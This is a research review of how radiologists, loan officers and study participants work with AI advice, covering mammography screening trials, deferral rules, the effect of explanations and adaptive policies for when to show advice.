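*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. It compared women who had at least one radiologist read their scans with AI support to women whose radiologists both read without it.

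Two radiologists still read each scan in both groups. The AI, made by the German company Vara, tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal" and gave no prediction for most of the rest. It applied a "safety net" to about 1.5% of scans. The software showed an alert only if a radiologist judged one of these scans unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group (6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000 women). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

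The design is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the usual software had better zoom and worked more smoothly with colleagues' annotations. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans and so more cancers. The researchers noticed this during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

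They corrected for it by giving more weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. The correction is reasonable, and the result held up in several alternative analyses. However, the rates before adjustment were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical model. MASAI's random assignment avoids this problem.

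PRAIM also has no results yet on interval cancers. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ, compared with 23 of 76 (30%) in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM.

The study provides more information than MASAI about the effect of an alert. The software showed the safety net for 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. According to the paper, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. A radiologist who expects a safety net may also read a scan less carefully the first time.

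In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among scans tagged "normal". If the clinics had skipped human reading of those scans, they would have done 56.7% fewer readings and missed the 20 cancers. In the researchers' simulation of this policy, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. A clinic would have to weigh the missed cancers against what its radiologists could do with the time saved.

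### When confidence is a sound trigger

A hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist assumes that raising the confidence threshold makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate. Doku proves that this holds at every threshold only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the AI is more accurate than it is across all the cases above the band.

Suppose an AI is right about 96% of the scans it scores between 80% and 90% confidence, but only 93% of those it scores above 90%, because images from a new machine receive misleadingly high scores. Raising the threshold for automatic decisions from 80% to 90% would send more scans to radiologists and make the remaining automatic decisions less accurate. Doku proposes checking before deployment for ranges where accuracy falls as confidence rises, using data not used for training.

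Another common approach is to train a second model to recognise exceptional cases, those where the first model made large errors. Doku found that this approach deteriorates quickly. On film ratings, the second model's score for telling exceptional cases from ordinary ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from about 0.71 in training to about 0.62 on new data.

Validation on past scans can also become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The new data differed enough that the thresholds needed recalibration. A software update can have a similar effect. A later version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from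 87.1%, so the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would cover a different set of women. This change looks helpful, but the hospital should still check it before using the new version to route patients.

Even if an AI's confidence predicts its accuracy, it may not predict how much review would help, as with the two best tuberculosis systems. To check this, a hospital needs records of the AI's and the clinician's answers on the same cases.

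When the clinician instead makes every decision and uses the AI's confidence as advice, calibrated confidence may not be enough for her to decide well. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) starts from this earlier result.

Suppose the AI gives 100 women a 40% chance of cancer and another 100 women a 60% chance. If 40 of the first group and 60 of the second have cancer, the AI is perfectly calibrated. The radiologist is unsure about 50 women in each group. Of those 50, 25 have cancer in the lower-scoring group but only 15 in the higher-scoring group, perhaps because scars from old surgery both raise the AI's score and leave her unsure. If she gives priority to the unsure cases with higher scores, she will put the group with fewer cancers first.

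The paper proposes aligning the two kinds of confidence, which means that the chance of cancer never falls when the AI's confidence, the radiologist's or both rise. The radiologist's best policy is then a cutoff on the AI's score for each level of her own confidence. With five such levels and 100 possible AI scores, she would learn five cutoffs instead of 500 separate decisions. In tests on data from two studies of people doing simple tasks, assuming perfect alignment could speed up learning even where alignment was only approximate.

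A hospital could check for alignment by recording the radiologist's confidence before she sees the AI's. MASAI's procedure would not allow this, because its readers saw the risk score from the start.

### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

Most learning-to-defer systems treat the clinician as equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop, and their specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Among 100 healthy women, false alarms would rise from about 17 to about 28. A system trained on the radiologists' average performance would send them too few scans early in the morning and too many later.

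Mou and colleagues make the deferral rule depend on time. One version uses a separate rule for each part of the day. Another learns the usual pattern and also uses feedback on whether the clinician got the last deferred case right. The system handles more cases when it estimates that the clinician is tired, and defers more when she has recovered.

Researchers tested separate deferral rules, and a version that used feedback, on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy declined over each working day and partly recovered after breaks. They measured the chance that the combined system would rank a patient with a given condition above one without it. Averaged over 14 findings, this chance rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to 0.837 with the separate rules and 0.836 with the version that used feedback.

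The simulated radiologist's accuracy declined in a pattern taken from a real study of fatigue, but the researchers exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to compare. Her accuracy also depended only on the time, whereas a real radiologist who is tired may struggle mainly with hard cases. The size of the improvement is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital would gain.

The versions performed almost equally, which suggests that a timetable may be enough when fatigue follows a regular pattern. In a separate test on everyday photographs, withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Feedback would be hard to use in breast screening, where a missed diagnosis may not be discovered until an interval cancer appears up to two years later, long after the clinician's fatigue has passed.

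The system also gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to her to check. They also warn that employers could use records of clinicians' performance to monitor staff, and that letting the system take over from people it rates as unreliable reduces oversight of its own errors. They want clinicians to remain able to override it.

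### When deferral changes how people judge

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, argue that deferring cases to a human reviewer can turn a bias in the algorithm into a bias in human judgement. An AI trained on few examples of a condition will tend to be unsure about cases of it and defer a disproportionate share of them. The reviewer then sees an unusual mix of cases, which may distort her decisions.

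Three deferral methods were first tested on chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, which appeared in only 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

They then asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% that were not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when few were. The same pattern appeared for galaxies that were not smooth, so people did worse on whichever kind they saw most.

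Researchers have found the opposite in airport security and breast screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row. In the skewed groups, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. The analysis was exploratory, and participants received no feedback on their answers.

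It is less clear that deferral would harm a radiologist in this way. If 3.2% of all X-rays show a collapsed lung and the system defers as it did in the test, between 12% and 16% of the deferred X-rays will show one, a more even mix than the radiologist would see without deferral. This might help her if the main danger is that she misses rare conditions. But the experiment shows that a reviewer's accuracy can depend on which cases the system sends, so accuracy measured on an ordinary mix may not hold for deferred cases. This is another reason to treat CoDoC's simulated results with caution.

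Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be an uneven mix and designing deferral systems to account for how that mix affects reviewers' accuracy. The MASAI trial did something close to the first. Its readers had separate lists for single and double reading and could see each scan's risk score, so they knew when they were reading scans from a group in which roughly one woman in 20 had cancer. The trial did not test whether knowing this made them more accurate.

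## Experiments on whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

Under the threshold rule, a €4 explanation for the officer reviewing a €400 loan pays for itself only if it prevents more than one error per hundred reviews. Across dozens of experiments on how much explanations improve people's decisions, the average improvement is close to that break-even point.

### Three ways to measure the benefit

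In the standard experiment, researchers choose cases whose correct answers they know, such as past loans that borrowers did or didn't repay. They randomly assign participants to judge the cases alone, with an AI's advice, or with the advice and an explanation, and compare the groups' accuracy. In a variant, each participant goes through these conditions in turn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that showed participants the prediction and the explanation separately, to isolate what each added to the same decision.

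Suppose an experiment with loan officers produced these invented results:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Officers with AI advice | 77% |
| Officers with AI advice and an explanation | 78% |

Officers do eight percentage points better with advice and an explanation than with no help. The advice accounts for seven of those points and the explanation for only one. Even with both, the officers do two points worse than the AI alone.

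A bank needs each of these comparisons for a different decision. The first shows whether the system helps its officers at all, and the second shows whether explanations are worth paying for. The third shows whether officers and AI achieve human–AI synergy, which means doing better together than either does alone. A vendor who reports only the eight-point gain is being accurate, but the bank could easily credit the explanation with most of it.

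### How much explanations add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), combined 33 studies in which people made right-or-wrong decisions. Haag expresses each difference in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' accuracy varied.

People who had AI advice with explanations beat people without help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). They beat people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). In one experiment on used-car prices, the standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so on that scale the differences would be about six points and one point.

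Even the estimate of one point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from faults such as unclear randomisation or dropping participants after assignment. The advantage of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.14).

On the car experiment's scale, an effect of 0.05 would prevent about six errors per thousand reviews. A €4 explanation would pay for itself once the loss from an error exceeded about €700, and on a €20,000 loan it would save about €115 per review. So a small benefit can justify an explanation when the stakes are high. But the interval also includes small negative effects, and the losses from those would also grow with the stakes.

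No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect of feature attributions was statistically significant, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

Haag suggests that an explanation works when it suits the mental demands of the task. Differences between studies accounted for about half of the variation in results, but most of that came from five unusual results. Without them, the share fell to 15% and the average effect was 0.10. How well the explanation suited the task may account for the five unusual results, but in the others the benefit was small across quite different tasks.

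Such a small effect is also hard to detect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.09, and most have far fewer. This helps explain why individual studies disagree. It also means that a study can find no significant benefit even if there was one.

Haag left out studies that gave the same people several kinds of help, because practice could affect the later results. A study with this design had similar results for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

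### Clinicians with a biased AI

An average gain in accuracy can hide how reviewers perform when the AI's advice is wrong, which is when they are most needed. A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure.

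The clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that influenced the model. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

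The difference between those two losses could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't rule out some protection. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

The heatmaps gave some indication of the fault, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in patients over 80. To benefit from this, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and then discount its advice. That is difficult for someone concentrating on the patient's lungs.

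Today's systems can explain themselves in sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap, but the problem remains. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

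### More agreement without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured separately how people treat right and wrong advice. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had determined the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation.

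| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points. Three-quarters of the advice was correct, so accepting correct advice more often added about 3.5 points, while rejecting wrong advice slightly less often subtracted about 0.6.

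The explanations seem to have worked by making people agree with the AI more often, which is useful only if the AI is usually right. Suppose an explanation raises agreement by the same amount, Δ, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions changes by

Δ(2a − 1)

A ten-point rise in agreement with the AI therefore raises accuracy by five points when the AI is right in 75% of cases, leaves it unchanged at 50%, and lowers it by two points at 40%.

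This is a particular problem for escalation because a system that defers its least certain cases sends reviewers the cases where its advice is weakest. On unfamiliar inputs, the system can be wrong most of the time, as the river classifier was at some stations. An explanation that helps with an ordinary mix of cases may therefore fail to help with escalated ones, or make those decisions worse. An organisation should test its explanations on the cases its reviewers will see.

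The car buyers would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the AI's advice. Their average accuracy was instead between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on what they saw. They overruled the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, which looks like a way to check the AI. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

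Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. Agreement between two independent appraisers would be better confirmation. A bank that wants to show its officers several outputs for one loan should first check on past files whether the outputs are more accurate when they agree.

Explanations may also encourage overreliance by changing how people see the AI and their own role. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people use an AI's help to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw feature attributions. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one.

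People who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But they also tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and people with either attitude tended to make the mistake more often. A plausible explanation is that an officer who thinks of a refusal as the system's decision has less reason to check it. But the researchers measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so they can't show that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

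### Explaining the AI's doubts

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining why an AI is unsure prevents overreliance better than defending its answer. In the experiment, 208 people each assessed eight factual claims. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty score. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read what had raised or lowered the AI's certainty, such as a conflict between two sources, and a third received no explanation.

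Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research, much as a loan officer might accept a proposal or pass it to a specialist.

| | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents every time | 55% | 57% | 83% |

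The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. If they are real, they mainly suggest that people who read about the AI's doubts were more cautious in general, because they used fewer correct verdicts as well as fewer wrong ones.

Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. In one example, the AI judged a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. The explanation listed one passage that raised the AI's certainty because it contradicted the claim, and two that lowered it because their wording resembled the claim's. This may describe the AI's behaviour accurately, but it does little to help the reader decide whether windmills repay the energy used to build them.

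Participants said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than on any other source. Those who had an explanation read fewer documents but did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have been adequate summaries. Reading fewer documents would be riskier in work where they often contain something the AI has missed.

It probably also mattered that the documents opened inside the task. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. This supports Lonkar's proposal to put the source passage beside the extracted figure.

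Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, although neither measurably changed how they used the AI's verdicts. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, similarly found no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations influenced the doses they prescribed. An organisation therefore can't establish that its explanations work by asking reviewers whether they find them helpful.

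### When reviewers learn the outcome

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Across 370 results from 74 studies, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). It tended to do better than either alone when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and add new studies, estimates an average shortfall of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

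These averages don't show that escalation fails, because in nearly all of Vaccaro and colleagues' studies people made the final decision on every case, including the ones where the AI was much more reliable. A good escalation system sends people only the cases where they are likely to improve the decision, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with its second readings.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments also gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 studies and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten studies gave participants feedback on outcomes.

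Feedback on outcomes could make explanations much more useful. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of the applicants it refuses mainly because of debt, but only 60% of those it refuses mainly because of a short time in their job. An officer working alone is right about 75% of each group. She can see from the explanation which reason applies, but not that the AI is less reliable on the second. If she learns the outcomes of enough cases, she can start to follow the AI on debt and use her own judgement on employment. If the groups are the same size, dividing the cases this way would make the decisions right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% for either her or the AI alone.

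The re-analysis found a pattern consistent with this among the results where people had explanations. Positive figures mean that people and AI together did better than either did alone.

| Feedback on outcomes | Number of results | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The figure without feedback is clearly negative, but the one with feedback is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between them at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When people had no explanations, feedback was not associated with a clear difference in synergy.

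None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so this evidence is correlational. The studies with feedback also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and only four of them tested explanations. If a couple of those four used tasks that suited people well, that could produce much of the pattern. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This is reassuring, but a combination of features, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

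The figure of −0.31 doesn't mean that adding explanations made people's decisions worse, so it doesn't contradict Haag's finding that explanations help slightly. Haag compared AI advice with explanations to AI advice alone, while Berger and colleagues compared the human-AI combination with the better of the human and the AI. In the invented loan experiment, the explanation raised the officers' accuracy from 77% to 78%, a small gain by Haag's measure, but synergy was still negative because the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

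Feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt, but that is hard to provide in some of the work where explanations matter most. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a missed cancer may not appear for two years. Reviewers could instead practise on old cases with known outcomes, or be told whether they caught errors planted to test them. Loan officers would learn about wrong approvals from old files, but very little about wrong refusals.

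### Whether participants could have found the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object that researchers in many experiments blame participants for errors they could not have avoided. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Of the studies they examined, 39 reported flawed decisions, and only ten of those gave at least one group of participants that much information.

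In their example, study participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. To choose well, a participant needs to know how often flights are delayed, how the AI's predictions relate to actual delays, and how the researchers will score her choices. Suppose booking a punctual flight earns 10 points, booking a delayed one loses 20, and not booking scores zero. If the chance of delay is 40%, booking loses two points on average, so she should not book. A participant who doesn't know the scoring may reasonably book because the flight will probably be on time. The researchers could then mistake her different goal for poor judgement.

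Hullman and colleagues also object to judging a choice only by its result. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast is sensible even if the day stays dry. The usual measure of overreliance ignores whether a choice was sensible when it was made. In the used-car experiment, a participant who accepted all the AI's advice would have had the worst possible score for overreliance, because she would have followed every piece of wrong advice. But she would also have been right 75% of the time, well above the average in any group. Unless she had some way to recognise the wrong advice, accepting all the AI's advice was sensible.

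This is a strong objection to the claim that people use AI advice irrationally, but a weaker one to comparisons of advice with and without explanations. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random and both groups lack the same information, the difference between them still measures the explanation's effect under those conditions. Haag's small average effect therefore remains good evidence about explanations given to poorly informed people, but is weaker evidence about reviewers who know how often the AI errs and the consequences of each kind of error.

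Many real reviewers don't know these things either. A loan officer may never have seen the system's error rate for applicants like the one in front of her, and her employer may not have told her how to weigh a wrong refusal against a bad loan, so the experiments may describe her situation quite well. Her employer could give her that information before spending money on more elaborate explanations.

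## Interfaces that choose when to show advice or an explanation

Most of these experiments gave each participant the same kind of help on every case. Software can instead vary the help, for example by showing a loan officer the system's proposal on some files and hiding it on others. The officer still decides every file and the software only controls what she sees beforehand, whereas in deferral the system decides some cases itself.

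### Two early designs

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the reviews, the software highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. When the AI was confident, it highlighted only the words supporting the AI's answer. When the AI was less confident, it also marked the words supporting the opposite answer in a second colour, to make the reader think more carefully.

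The 1,626 participants were about as accurate as the AI, and participants working with the AI did better than either alone. But no explanation, including the adaptive one, significantly improved on showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

Low AI confidence is a poor reason to make someone doubt the AI if she is even more likely to be wrong. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore also estimated the person's chance of being right. Their participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged a few cases. The software inferred the rules she seemed to be using, and she corrected them. For each new case, the software calculated how often her rules gave the right answer on similar cases with known answers.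 If her rules were right on five of ten similar cases and the AI was 65% confident, the AI was more likely to be right.

Ma and colleagues tested three interfaces that used estimates of how likely the participant and the AI each were to be right. The first displayed both estimates. When the participant was more likely to be right, the second asked for the participant's answer before revealing the AI's, and the third showed the AI's explanation without its recommendation. In an experiment with 293 people, all three led participants to rely on the AI more appropriately than the usual displays did, especially when the AI was wrong.

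### Learning when advice helps

Ma and colleagues compared the person alone with the AI alone. But advice can fail even when the AI is more accurate, because the person may ignore correct advice and follow wrong advice. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much the advice would change the person's error rate.

Their policy observes only the case, such as the text of an email. It sees neither the correct answer nor the advice that it may show. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the chance that a person errs without the advice and r₁(x) the chance that she errs with it. The value of showing the advice is

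V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

The designer also sets a budget B, the largest share of cases on which the software may show advice. A budget makes sense when the advice is costly, as a laboratory test would be. The policy minimises people's expected errors within that budget. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy shows the advice when V(x) is at least

λ = max(0, q)

where q is the value that a share B of all cases exceed. The software therefore spends its budget on the cases where advice helps most, and leaves some of it unspent if the remaining advice would do harm.

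Nobody can observe V(x) directly, because a person judging an email has either seen the advice or not. The researchers instead estimated it by comparing two similar groups from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 300 people each classified 20 emails, drawn from a set of 1,000, as fraudulent or legitimate, and a random half of the participants saw the AI's prediction on every email. The researchers used these answers to train models that estimate how often people misjudge a given email with and without advice. The models estimate errors on fraudulent and legitimate emails separately, because advice may help people catch fraud while making them too suspicious of genuine messages. Another model estimates the chance that the email is fraudulent, which determines how much weight each error rate gets.

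### One email through the policy

One email in the study has the subject line "Verify ownership of your account now" and warns that readers who don't update their details within 24 hours will lose their accounts. The table compares this email with an ordinary newsletter, using invented estimates.

| | Account warning | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is fraudulent | 80% | 10% |
| Errors without advice, if fraudulent / if legitimate | 30% / 40% | 40% / 10% |
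| Errors with advice, if fraudulent / if legitimate | 10% / 50% | 30% / 20% |
| Overall chance of error without advice | 32% | 13% |
| Overall chance of error with advice | 18% | 21% |
| Value of showing the advice | 14 points | −8 points |

For the account warning, the chance of error without advice is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40%, or 32%. Advice lowers it to 18%, a drop of 14 points. If the budget puts the threshold at 10 points, the software shows the reader the AI's verdict, and she then makes her own choice. The software withholds the verdict on the newsletter whatever the budget, because the false alarms caused by the advice would outnumber the missed frauds it prevented.

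A rule that shows advice on the hardest cases would also start with the account warning, whose status is less certain. But with a large enough budget, it would show advice on the newsletter too, because it doesn't account for the harm advice can do.

The newsletter result depends on counting missed frauds and false alarms equally, as in the experiments. If a missed fraud counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, showing advice reduces the expected loss on the newsletter from 0.89 to 0.78 false alarms, so the advice becomes worth showing. The threshold rule can include such weights, and a company should set them before it lets software withhold warnings.

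### What the policy achieved

The researchers first tested the policy on answers that people had already given. They used the emails and 1,200 blurred and noisy photographs, each from one of 16 categories. The advice for a photograph was a list of likely categories, designed to include the right one 95% of the time.

| | Advice never shown | Advice always shown | Policy at its best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
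| Emails | 79% correct | 76% correct | 81% correct (budget 30%) |
| Photographs | 77% correct | 85% correct | 86% correct (budget 90%) |

Selection matters more on the emails, where constant advice made people less accurate. A rule based on uncertainty never beat showing no advice there.

The policy can also make things worse. With email budgets of 70% or more, accuracy fell slightly below the level without advice, because the policy overestimated the value of advice on some emails. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. If the software shows advice on a share b of cases and e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in its estimates of V, the policy can raise people's error rate by at most

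√b · e − λb

With b at 30%, e at 10 percentage points and λ at 5 points, that is about 4 points.

Choosing when to show advice also can't help if the advice is uninformative. When the lists had to include the right category 99% of the time, 387 of the 1,200 photographs had lists containing all 16 categories. Under that requirement, no policy for choosing when to show the lists clearly beat always showing them.

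The researchers recruited 545 new participants, who each classified 20 emails or photographs. For about half of them, the policy chose when to show advice. The rest could request advice, with a limit of either six or 14 items.

| | Policy chose | Participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy on emails | 82% | 83% |
| Followed the advice on photographs | 91% | 93% |
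| Followed the advice on emails | 85% | 96% |

The differences in accuracy on photographs and in following advice on emails were statistically significant. People seem to have been less willing to accept advice on emails when they hadn't asked for it. If the AI's verdict had replaced their answer whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85%. That is significantly better than the 82% they achieved, but not significantly better than the 83% in the group that chose for itself.

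The advantage on photographs may come from more advice rather than better-chosen advice. Participants who could request help on 14 photographs asked for it on six, on average, while the policy showed it on 14. They had some reason to hold back, because ties for a bonus went to people who made fewer requests. The study did not include a group that received the same amount of advice on randomly chosen photographs, which would have separated the two explanations.

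In the email training data, people saw advice on every email or on none, but the policy shows it on only some. The lower rate of following advice suggests that people may respond differently when it is intermittent, which would make the policy's estimates of V inaccurate. A company could reduce this problem by retraining the policy on decisions people made while using it.

### Matching the help to the task

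Giacchetta and colleagues decide whether to show a fixed kind of help, but the best kind may differ between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in April 2026, compared several kinds of help on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six out of ten in each task, and gave each kind to 20 students.

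On the puzzles, students were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI help. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option to the AI's answer made no significant difference. On the LSAT questions, accuracy was 48.5% with the AI's answer alone, 47.0% with probabilities, 55.5% with an expert's explanation and 72.5% with an explanation by ChatGPT-5. Only the last group was more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time.

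An explanation in words may suit a verbal argument better than a visual pattern. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, where ChatGPT-5 often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. But the two experiments differed in both model and task, so they can't show which difference mattered.

The researchers also calculated the effect of applying a simple rule to the puzzles. Under this rule, the AI's answer was used if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the AI's second choice, and the student's answer was used otherwise. For example, the AI's answer would be used if the two probabilities were 48% and 30%, but not if they were 35% and 30%.

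This rule scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who had seen the probabilities. It kept 95.0% of the AI's correct answers, while the students accepted 75.8%. The rule corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, 31.2% compared with the students' 37.5%.

The researchers treat 69.5% only as a benchmark because they applied the rule afterwards to the answers of those same 20 students. No student worked under the rule, and students might try less hard if they knew the AI could override them. The rule also lets the AI decide the clear cases. Where a person must make the final decision, the researchers suggest using probabilities to signal which recommendations need closer scrutiny. That would be a display policy, but they did not test it, and the 69.5% does not apply to it.

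### Estimating an explanation's value in advance

Before building an adaptive interface, a designer can check whether the explanation contains information that reviewers don't already use. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to propose such a check. They start with a perfectly rational reader who has the whole file and knows how its contents relate to outcomes. An explanation adds nothing for this reader, because the software computes it from the file and the AI's prediction. It can therefore help only people who don't use all the relevant information in the file on their own.

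The method has three steps. First, the designer estimates how much better the rational reader would do with the file than by always making the same choice. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. Second, the designer takes decisions that people made without the explanation and estimates how much better the rational reader could predict outcomes from those decisions and the explanation than from the decisions alone. Finally, the designer gives the explanation to a random group of people and measures its effect.

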